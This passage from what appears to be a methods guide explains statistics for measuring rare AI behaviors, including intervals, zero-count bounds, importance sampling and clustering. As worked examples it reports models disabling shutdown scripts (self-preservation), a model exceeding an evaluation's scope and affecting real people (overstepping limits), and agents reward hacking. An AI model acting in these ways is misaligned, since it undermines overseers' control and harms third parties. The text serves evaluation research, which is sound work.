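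At 100 observations, the nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, with 10,000 resamples each, also fell well short of their nominal coverage. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to theirs at all four sample sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. They also show that in real data from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some of the standard intervals extend past 0% or 100% and others have zero width.

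The simulation understates the problem for rare behaviors. It drew true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so only about one in twenty was below 5%. The 92.5% average therefore mostly reflects moderate rates, where the Wald interval works fairly well. At a true rate of 3% with 100 runs, the Wald interval's coverage is 80%.

The simulation also favors the uniform prior because the true rates followed it, and a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average when the true rates follow its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tested data whose true rates clustered around particular values or were fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. With little data, a mismatched prior could make the Bayesian intervals too wide, but their coverage generally stayed at least as high as that of the standard method. A fixed success rate of 95% is equivalent to a failure rate of 5%, so these tests did not include rates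 as low as 1%.

Both papers agree that every evaluation needs error bars, and neither recommends the bootstrap for a simple rate. Bowyer and colleagues accept using the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They don't dispute that it is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how large a sample must be. They see no reason to risk using it when the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

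At moderate rates, the Wald and Wilson intervals are so close that few decisions would depend on which one is used. For example, one of Miller's fictional models scores 83.6% on a benchmark with 164 questions, or about 137 correct answers. The Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%.

For rare behaviors, the size of the sample is the wrong thing to argue about, because what matters is the expected number of occurrences. Calculations by McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, make this clear:

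| Expected occurrences | True rate | Runs | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage | Clopper–Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63.2% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 63.2% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |

Ten thousand runs are no better than a hundred if the expected number of occurrences is one in both. So neither "a few hundred" nor "thousands" of runs is a safe threshold for a team that studies rare behavior.

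Wilson intervals already appear in research on language models. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 models on 230 requests for advice. In 35 of these, the user needed only comfort, and a model failed if it offered unwanted solutions. With so few requests, 8 failures give a rate of 22.9% and a Wilson interval of 12.1% to 39.0%. The Wald interval would be 8.9% to 36.8%, which is lower at both ends.

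### Margins relative to the rate

The margin of error is half the width of an interval. A margin of one percentage point is tight for a rate of 30%, since the interval runs from 29% to 31%. For a rate of 1%, the interval runs from 0% to 2%, so the behavior could happen once in 50 runs or once in 5,000. McGrath and Burke therefore divide the margin by the rate. They recommend keeping this relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5, because larger values leave the rate too uncertain and smaller ones require more observations than most studies can collect.

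For planning, the Wald formula gives the number of runs needed for a relative margin r at an expected rate p:

n = z²(1 − p) / (r²p)

| Expected rate | A one-point margin as a share of the rate | Runs for a relative margin of 0.5 | Runs for a relative margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 36 | 900 |
| 10% | 10% | 140 | 3,500 |
| 3% | 33% | 500 | 12,400 |
| 1% | 100% | 1,500 | 38,000 |

Multiplying both sides of the formula by p gives the expected number of occurrences. At any low rate, a relative margin of 0.5 requires about 15 occurrences and a margin of 0.1 requires about 380. The study with 3 occurrences in 100 runs has far fewer than either. Its Wilson interval has a margin of 3.7 percentage points, which is 1.2 times the observed rate.

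McGrath and Burke add that the choice of method matters little for a team that meets this standard. With a true rate of 1% and 1,600 runs, coverage is 94.0% for Wald, 95.9% for Wilson and 97.1% for Clopper–Pearson. The intervals are also close. For 15 occurrences in 500 runs, the interval is 1.5% to 4.5% with Wald, 1.8% to 4.9% with Wilson and 1.7% to 4.9% with Clopper–Pearson.

Wald intervals can be unreliable for rare events even in very large studies. McGrath and Burke reanalyzed a trial of a COVID-19 vaccine in which 8 of 21,720 vaccinated people caught the disease after their second dose. The observed rate is 0.037% and the Wald interval is 0.011% to 0.062%, a relative margin of 0.69. If the true rate equaled the observed one, Wald intervals would cover it only 89.2% of the time at this sample size, compared with 95.2% for Wilson intervals.

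A wide interval can still show that a rate is below a threshold. If a team only needs to know whether a behavior occurs in fewer than 10% of runs, 3 occurrences in 100 runs are enough, since the upper limits of all the intervals are below 9%. The relative margin matters when someone will use the rate itself, for instance to estimate how many incidents to expect in a million runs.

### Choosing a method

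For a single rate from independent runs, the following rule covers most cases:

- **Use Wilson by default.** It has a simple formula, never gives a negative limit, and keeps its coverage close to 95% at most rates a safety study will meet.
- **Use Clopper–Pearson when a decision depends on a limit,** such as a release rule that requires the upper limit to be below 5%. Here a guaranteed 95% is worth a slightly wider interval.
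- **Use a Bayesian interval to state a probability** or to build on earlier evidence. Publish the prior, and show the result under a uniform or Jeffreys prior as well if the main one is more informative.
- **Use Wald only with many occurrences and many non-occurrences.** In McGrath and Burke's calculations for low rates, it takes roughly 30 expected occurrences to keep coverage within two points of 95%, and 65 to 80 to keep it within one.

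Zero occurrences need separate treatment, and runs that share scenarios or paraphrases usually need wider intervals than any of these formulas give.

In Python, the SciPy library computes all three recommended intervals:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

k, n = 3, 100
result = binomtest(k, n)
print(result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson"))
print(result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact"))  # Clopper–Pearson
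print(beta(k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5).interval(0.95))                    # Jeffreys prior
```

The team should name its interval method in a written plan before the runs start. With 3 occurrences in 100, the 95% Wilson interval starts at 1.03% and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval at 0.62%. A team that picked a method after seeing the results could therefore choose whether to report that the true rate is above 1%.

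## Reporting zero occurrences and rates too low to observe

If a model shows a behavior in none of 100 runs, the true rate could still be a few percent. The study can only put an upper bound on the rate, and that bound falls slowly as runs are added. For behaviors as rare as one in a million, researchers have therefore developed methods that need fewer runs but more assumptions.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

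Suppose the true rate is p. One run has no occurrence with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all have none with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the 95% upper bound, fewer than 5% of studies would end without an occurrence. After 5 runs with no occurrences, the bound is 45%, so a model that disables the shutdown script almost half the time could still pass a five-run test. The bound is 26% after 10 such runs and 3.0% after 100.

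The rule of three is a shortcut for the same bound. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it when a side effect they are looking for never appears in a trial.

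| Runs, none with the behavior | One-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula and the shortcut becomes 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) notes that being able to choose the confidence level can matter in a small pilot study.

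The last column is higher because the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05. A one-sided bound makes sense when the only question is how high the rate could be. A table that also contains nonzero counts should use two-sided limits throughout. If a team switches to the one-sided bound only when the count is zero, coverage drops a little, to 94% with 100 runs and a true rate of 3%.

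When a behavior never occurs, Wald and bootstrap intervals run from 0% to 0%, because 100 scores of 0 have no spread. The upper bound avoids this because it is calculated from how likely zero occurrences would be at each possible true rate.

With no occurrences, a Bayesian upper limit stays above zero but depends heavily on the prior. For 0 in 100, the 95% upper limit is 2.9% with a uniform prior and 1.9% with the Jeffreys prior.

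An upper bound should not be read as an estimate. Regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. Ranking language models by their upper bounds would have the same effect. A model with 0 occurrences in 20 runs has a bound of 14%, while one with 30 in 1,000 has a bound of about 4%. The first would look more dangerous only because it had fewer runs.

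### How many runs rule out a given rate

Solving the formula for n gives the number of runs needed to rule out a rate p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 runs with no occurrences, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, there is only a 22% chance that 299 runs will contain no occurrences. A plan that allows one occurrence needs 473 runs to rule out 1%.

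The team cannot simply start a new batch after an occurrence, because repeated attempts make it more likely that some batch will have none by chance. At a true rate of 1%, a batch of 299 runs has no occurrences about 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten such batches has none is 40%.

### What "eliminated" and "100% compliance" can mean

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports no bypasses in 100 runs of o4-mini with the clarified prompt, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no failures in 1,000 runs, which lowers the bound to 0.3%. Google DeepMind nevertheless writes that the resistance "vanishes" with clear instructions, and that the same instructions "eliminate" shutdown subversion in o3 and o4-mini. For those two models, 500 runs without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million runs.

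"100% compliance" accurately describes 100 runs in which the model always complied, but readers are likely to take it as a property of the model. A safer sentence is: "With the clarified prompt, the model bypassed shutdown in 0 of 100 runs (one-sided 95% upper bound: 3.0%)."

A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the team looked. When a medical study claims "no adverse effects", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study included and how long it followed them. BlueDot's program detected resistance by checking for a file, so its zero covers only resistance that leaves that file behind.

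### No occurrences in any scenario

Suppose a team makes 40 runs in each of 25 scenarios and never sees the behavior. With 1,000 runs, the formula gives a bound of 0.3% on the average rate over those 25 scenarios. The bound does not extend to other scenarios, because runs that share a scenario tend to turn out alike.

When a claim is about similar scenarios in general, n is the number of scenarios tested. If the behavior appears in none of 25 scenarios, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11%, so up to 11% of similar scenarios might still produce it, however many times each tested scenario was run. More runs per scenario help only by detecting the behavior in scenarios where it is less frequent.

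The gap between the two bounds can be large. If one in ten similar scenarios triggers the behavior in half of its runs and the others never do, the average rate is 5%. But 7% of the time, a random sample of 25 scenarios would include none that trigger the behavior, and the team would then report a bound of 0.3%.

Getting the scenario bound below 1% takes 299 scenarios. The calculation also assumes that the team drew its scenarios at random from the population it wants to describe. Researchers usually write scenarios by hand, so the 11% bound may be too low. BlueDot tested a single clarified prompt in a single environment, so n = 1 and the bound is 95%, which is almost no evidence about how other clarified prompts would do in other environments.

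### Behaviors that testing misses and deployment finds

If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test with 1,000 runs misses it 90% of the time. A million uses of the same model would produce about 100 cases. A team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and about 150,000 to estimate its rate to within 50%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much a single output per prompt misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get around safety training. They first took one output at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1. A language model scored the outputs. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful output:

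| Model | One output | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Scoring errors could account for part of the increase. If the scorer wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, a request that never produced harm would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag across 10,000 outputs. The experiment does show that a single output is a poor guide to whether a request can produce harm, but the exact percentages are reliable only if the scorer is almost never wrong.

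### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They work with each prompt's elicitation probability, the rate at which that prompt produces the behavior. Two prompts may both show nothing in ten runs while one has a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. Their method uses this difference, in four steps:

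1. Draw a few hundred prompts or more from the kind that users will send, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

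The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The theory predicts that the top end of most distributions takes one of three forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form.

A simplified example with two points shows how the line produces a forecast. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, each further tenfold step multiplies it by 0.75 again. It falls to 2.25 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.69 for the riskiest of 100,000, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 10^−1.69, or about 2%.

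Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

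The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which software can calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment with sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that included a self-preserving, power-seeking or self-copying answer. When no system prompt in the small set had raised that answer's probability above 50%, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

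The method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. It would fail if attackers adapt to the model or if the small set lacks the riskiest kind of prompt. It also needs a reasonably accurate rate for each of the riskiest prompts, and those rates may be too low to measure with plain runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often one model shows a behavior by using runs of a second model that shows it more often. The first model is the target and the second is the proposal. For each proposal output y_i, software calculates its probability under both models and gives it the weight

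w_i = P_target(y_i) / P_proposal(y_i)

The estimated rate is the weighted average of the marks, where h_i is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ w_i × h_i

Suppose the target produces only two harmful outputs, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008, so the true rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 10,000. The proposal produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4. Each output's weight is its target probability divided by its proposal probability, which is 0.0002 for both. In 100 proposal runs, about 50 are harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

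Now suppose a different proposal produces A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.0001. In 99% of studies with 100 runs, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, B usually appears once, with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate is about 80 times the true rate. These errors average out over many studies, so the method is unbiased. But almost every study would report a rate that is too low, and because all its harmful outputs have the same weight, the data would show no sign of the problem.

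Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express this trade-off as a formula:

variance of the estimate = (μ² / N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here μ is the true rate and r is the share of proposal runs that show the behavior. D is zero if the proposal makes every route to the behavior more likely by the same factor, and grows as the factors become more uneven. With r = 0.5 and D = 0, 100 runs give a standard error of 10% of μ, however low μ is. If μ is 1 in 10,000, plain sampling would need about a million runs for the same precision.

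Keeping D small is difficult with language models because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.05 at each of 100 tokens, the weight is 1.05^100, or about 130. Agent runs contain thousands of tokens, so their weights can be much larger.

### Using a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by activation steering. They average the target model's activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations during generation makes harmful outputs more common. To control the importance weights, they can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for all requests.

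The estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It was also at least as accurate as plain sampling for flattery and made-up facts, and its advantage was largest where these behaviors were rarest.

The comparison can't verify much lower rates. A request with 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 has a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful outputs. The experiment therefore can't confirm the probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that they report for one request to Phi-4.

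Even a correct estimate may apply only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4's probability of producing a harmful output was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. They then used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest probability among the other 70%, with good results. If they assigned rewordings to the two groups individually, most requests had versions in both, which would make the task easier than forecasting for new requests.

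A related approach combines the original model's scores at each token with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the less safe version. Researchers measure the rate at values of α where the behavior is common, then extend the trend to α = 1, which is the original model alone. If the rate is 40% at α = 0.4, 10% at 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.6, each step of 0.1 divides it by four, so four more steps give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000.

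Extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the rate keeps falling in a straight line, an empirical pattern with no theory behind it. It can also miss behavior that the original model shows in a different way from its less safe version. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. But those tests measured how well it separated prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs from prompts that produced none, and a method can do that well while getting the rates wrong.

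### Iterative unalignment and the cost of training

Activation steering needs examples of the behavior, which may be hard to find if the behavior is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to show the behavior more often, which they call iterative unalignment. In each of 300 training steps, the copy writes 128 outputs, and an update pushes it toward the behavior. The update uses a substitute score that gives useful feedback even when none of the outputs shows the behavior, and it penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original model. The penalty increases if the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the team draws new outputs from the copy and applies the usual importance-sampling formula.

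Yang and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly by estimating how often a chosen word or word fragment appears in a short text. The task has little to do with safety, but it let them calculate accurate reference rates down to one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates made from 128 outputs after training were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. For events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

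The advantage over plain sampling disappears for less rare events. In one experiment, the event was GPT-2 producing three given words in order within ten tokens. The table compares what each method needed to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. A total gain below 1 means that plain sampling needed less compute.

| Words, in order | True rate | Plain runs | Runs after training | Gain in runs | Gain with training cost included |
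|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.017× |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.42× |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.4× |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |

For the most common event, iterative unalignment needed one-twelfth as many runs as plain sampling but about 59 times as much total compute. Dividing the number of plain runs by the total gain shows that, in every row, the method used about as much compute as 69,000 plain runs, almost all of it for training.

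The number of plain runs in each row is close to 3/p, where p is the true rate. An estimate of zero is off by more than any finite factor, so the runs must produce at least one occurrence, and by the rule of three, 3/p runs have a 95% chance of doing so. For these events, training is worthwhile only when 3/p exceeds 69,000, that is, when the rate is below about 1 in 23,000. The threshold would differ for other models and behaviors, but the comparison works the same way. For a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs, a few hundred or a few thousand plain runs are almost certainly the better choice.

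Angell and colleagues use 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but that figure excludes the work of setting up their method. One proposal serves hundreds of requests, so the setup work per request is much smaller.

### Multilevel splitting and other step-by-step searches

Multilevel splitting breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score s that rises as a run gets closer to the behavior, and a series of thresholds L₁, L₂, ..., L_K, the last of which is the behavior itself. The probability is then a product:

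P(behavior) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × ... × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The method starts with a large set of random samples and sets the first threshold so that a fixed share of them pass. It discards the rest, copies the samples that passed, and changes the copies slightly at random without letting them fall below the threshold. It then repeats this with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of nine levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

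Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to a model's internal activations, because text is hard to change in small steps. They estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. The score is the gap between that token and its strongest competitor. They generate activations from a statistical distribution fitted to those that real inputs produce. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well the distribution fits, and some of the extreme activations the search finds may not correspond to any possible input.

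The tests covered 256 tokens with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion, on models with one, two and four layers. Methods that searched through inputs often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. An older activation-based method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was closest to the true rates on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

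Splitting usually ranked first when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) search through whole texts instead. They cut a text at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors extreme values of a score. Statistical reweighting then recovers the original probabilities. On a small model trained on children's stories, they estimated frequencies of unusually hard-to-read text that were far too low to measure with 4 million ordinary samples. The basic version needs only the model's outputs, so outside researchers could use it on models whose weights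 are private. But when Yang and colleagues tried it on their word-appearance events, it found none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Reporting an estimate from these methods

The rule of three does not apply when importance sampling finds no occurrences. The 3/n formula assumes that the samples come from the target model, but importance sampling draws them from a proposal that may rarely produce the outputs through which the target misbehaves. In the example with outputs A and B, sampling from a proposal that almost never produced either would repeatedly find zero occurrences, even though the target's rate was 1 in 10,000.

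The report should therefore give the plain result alongside the estimate, for example: "The model showed the behavior in 0 of 1,000 ordinary runs (one-sided 95% upper bound: 0.3%). Importance sampling with a steered version of the model gave an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the same prompt." It should also include the number of proposal runs that showed the behavior, the share of the estimate that came from the largest weight, and the total compute, including training. The team can test the method on a related behavior that is common enough to measure directly, perhaps 1 in 200. If importance sampling and direct measurement disagree there, readers should put little trust in the estimate for the rarer behavior.

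## Accounting for paraphrases, scenarios and random seeds

Runs that share a prompt, a scenario or a trained model form a cluster, and they tend to have similar outcomes. A thousand clustered runs can therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent ones, so the intervals from the earlier formulas are too narrow. The size of this error depends on the claim the team wants to make.

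### Which variation matters for which claim

Four things can vary between runs. The sampling seed determines the random draws that produce an output from a fixed model. A paraphrase rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, while a new scenario replaces the whole test situation. The training seed determines random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained the same way can behave differently.

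A team has to sample whatever its claim generalizes over:

| Claim | What the team must sample | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|
| This model disables the script in 3% of runs with this prompt | Sampling seeds | A run |
| It does so in 3% of runs however users word the request | Paraphrases | A paraphrase |
| It does so in 3% of runs in tasks of this kind | Scenarios | A scenario |
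| Models trained by this method do so in 3% of runs | Training seeds | A trained model |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides a real example of the narrowest claim. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, Wilson interval 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the scope of the evaluation and affected real people and organizations. The interval applies only to repeated runs of this challenge under these settings. Even a thousand more such runs would not show how much the rate varies across challenges.

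A rewording that changes the meaning is a new condition, not a paraphrase. For example, the clarified shutdown prompts told the model which instruction took priority, so averaging over the original and clarified versions would hide the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

### How much the outcomes vary in practice

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured variation across sampling seeds and temperatures. He gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label:

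| Model | Five answers at temperature 0 | Five answers at temperature 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these changes came from the scorer. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the scorer labeled 9 of those sets inconsistently. The distinction between refusal and partial compliance also matters. With only two labels, the average share over all 20 answers falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

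Despite these percentages, a model's overall rate can move by far less than 20 points between seeds, because changes in individual answers mostly cancel over hundreds of requests. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label in each answer has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 answers. Llama 3.1 8B fully complied in 5.9% of its answers, according to a second scorer. If a team asked each of the 876 requests once, sampling noise would give that average a standard error of at most 0.8 points.

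The differences between requests are much larger. Of 3,504 request-model pairs, 87% never produced full compliance in 20 answers. For the other 454, Larsen calculated that an attacker would need a median of two tries to get full compliance, which corresponds to a compliance rate of about 50%. Copyright requests had a compliance rate of 45.9%, and 89.3% of them were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many copyright requests the benchmark contains.

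Larsen recommends sampling at least three answers per request, because the most common label among three answers matches the most common label among all 20 for 95% of requests. This standard is unsuitable for rare behavior, because a request that produces harm in 5% of answers would usually get the label "refusal," and that label would count as correct.

Wording can affect a rate more than the random draw does, as Angell and colleagues found with Phi-4. They searched for the worst rewording, so their result doesn't show how much rewording typically changes a rate.

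*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests how often agents exploit flaws in a task instead of solving it, and the rate varied with the scenario. Simple changes that made the environments more difficult to exploit reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants, which a benchmark made up only of standard tasks would have missed.

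### The variance of an average over paraphrases

Suppose a team writes ten paraphrases of one shutdown prompt and makes 100 runs with each. The model disables the script in this many runs:

14, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

The average rate is 30/1,000 = 3%. To learn how the model behaves under other wordings of the same kind, the team should treat these ten paraphrases as a sample from a larger population. Let μ be the average true rate in that population and τ the standard deviation of those rates. The team uses k paraphrases and runs each one m times.

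The observed rate for one paraphrase differs from μ for two reasons. The true rate p of that paraphrase differs from the average, which contributes a variance of τ². The m runs then give only an estimate of p, which adds sampling noise with variance p(1 − p)/m. Averaged over all paraphrases, p(1 − p) equals μ(1 − μ) − τ². The average over k independent paraphrases divides both parts by k:

Var = τ²/k + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²] / (km)

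More runs per paraphrase shrink only the second term. The first term falls only if the team adds paraphrases.

To use the formula, the team needs τ. The ten observed rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, but part of that spread is sampling noise. The noise variance for one paraphrase is the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1), here 0.00028. Subtracting it from the observed variance of 0.00187 leaves 0.00159, so τ is about 4.0 points. With μ = 0.03 and τ = 0.04, the variance of the average is

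0.0016/10 + (0.0291 − 0.0016)/1,000 = 0.00016 + 0.0000275 = 0.0001875

The standard error is the square root, 1.37 percentage points. The binomial formula for 1,000 independent runs would give 0.54 points.

If the team only wants the average over these ten exact wordings, the first term disappears because the team has tested all of them. The standard error is then 0.52 points, slightly below the binomial figure. Each standard error is correct for its own claim, but a report is misleading if it uses the smaller one to support a claim about "shutdown prompts" in general.

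### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the marks of two runs in the same cluster. For runs scored 0 or 1, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

ρ = τ² / [μ(1 − μ)]

Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives

Var = [μ(1 − μ) / (km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the binomial variance for km independent runs. The second is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate.

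For the ten paraphrases:

- ρ = 0.0016 / 0.0291 = 0.055
- design effect = 1 + 99 × 0.055 = 6.44
- effective sample size = 1,000 / 6.44 ≈ 155

The 1,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 155 independent runs. A correlation of only 0.055 has this large an effect because the design effect formula multiplies it by 99, one less than the number of runs per paraphrase. With 1,000 runs per paraphrase, the same correlation would produce a design effect of 56.

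### Why more paraphrases beat more repeats

The table applies the formula to other ways of dividing up the runs, with the same average rate of 3% and the same spread of 4 points:

| Paraphrases | Runs with each | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.03 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.37 | 155 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.28 | 179 |
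| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.24 | 190 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 489 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 669 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.54 | 1,000 |

Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 10,000 with the same ten paraphrases raises the effective sample size only from 155 to 179. It can never exceed k/ρ, which is 182 here. Spreading 200 runs over 100 paraphrases gives a slightly more precise estimate than spreading 10,000 runs over ten.

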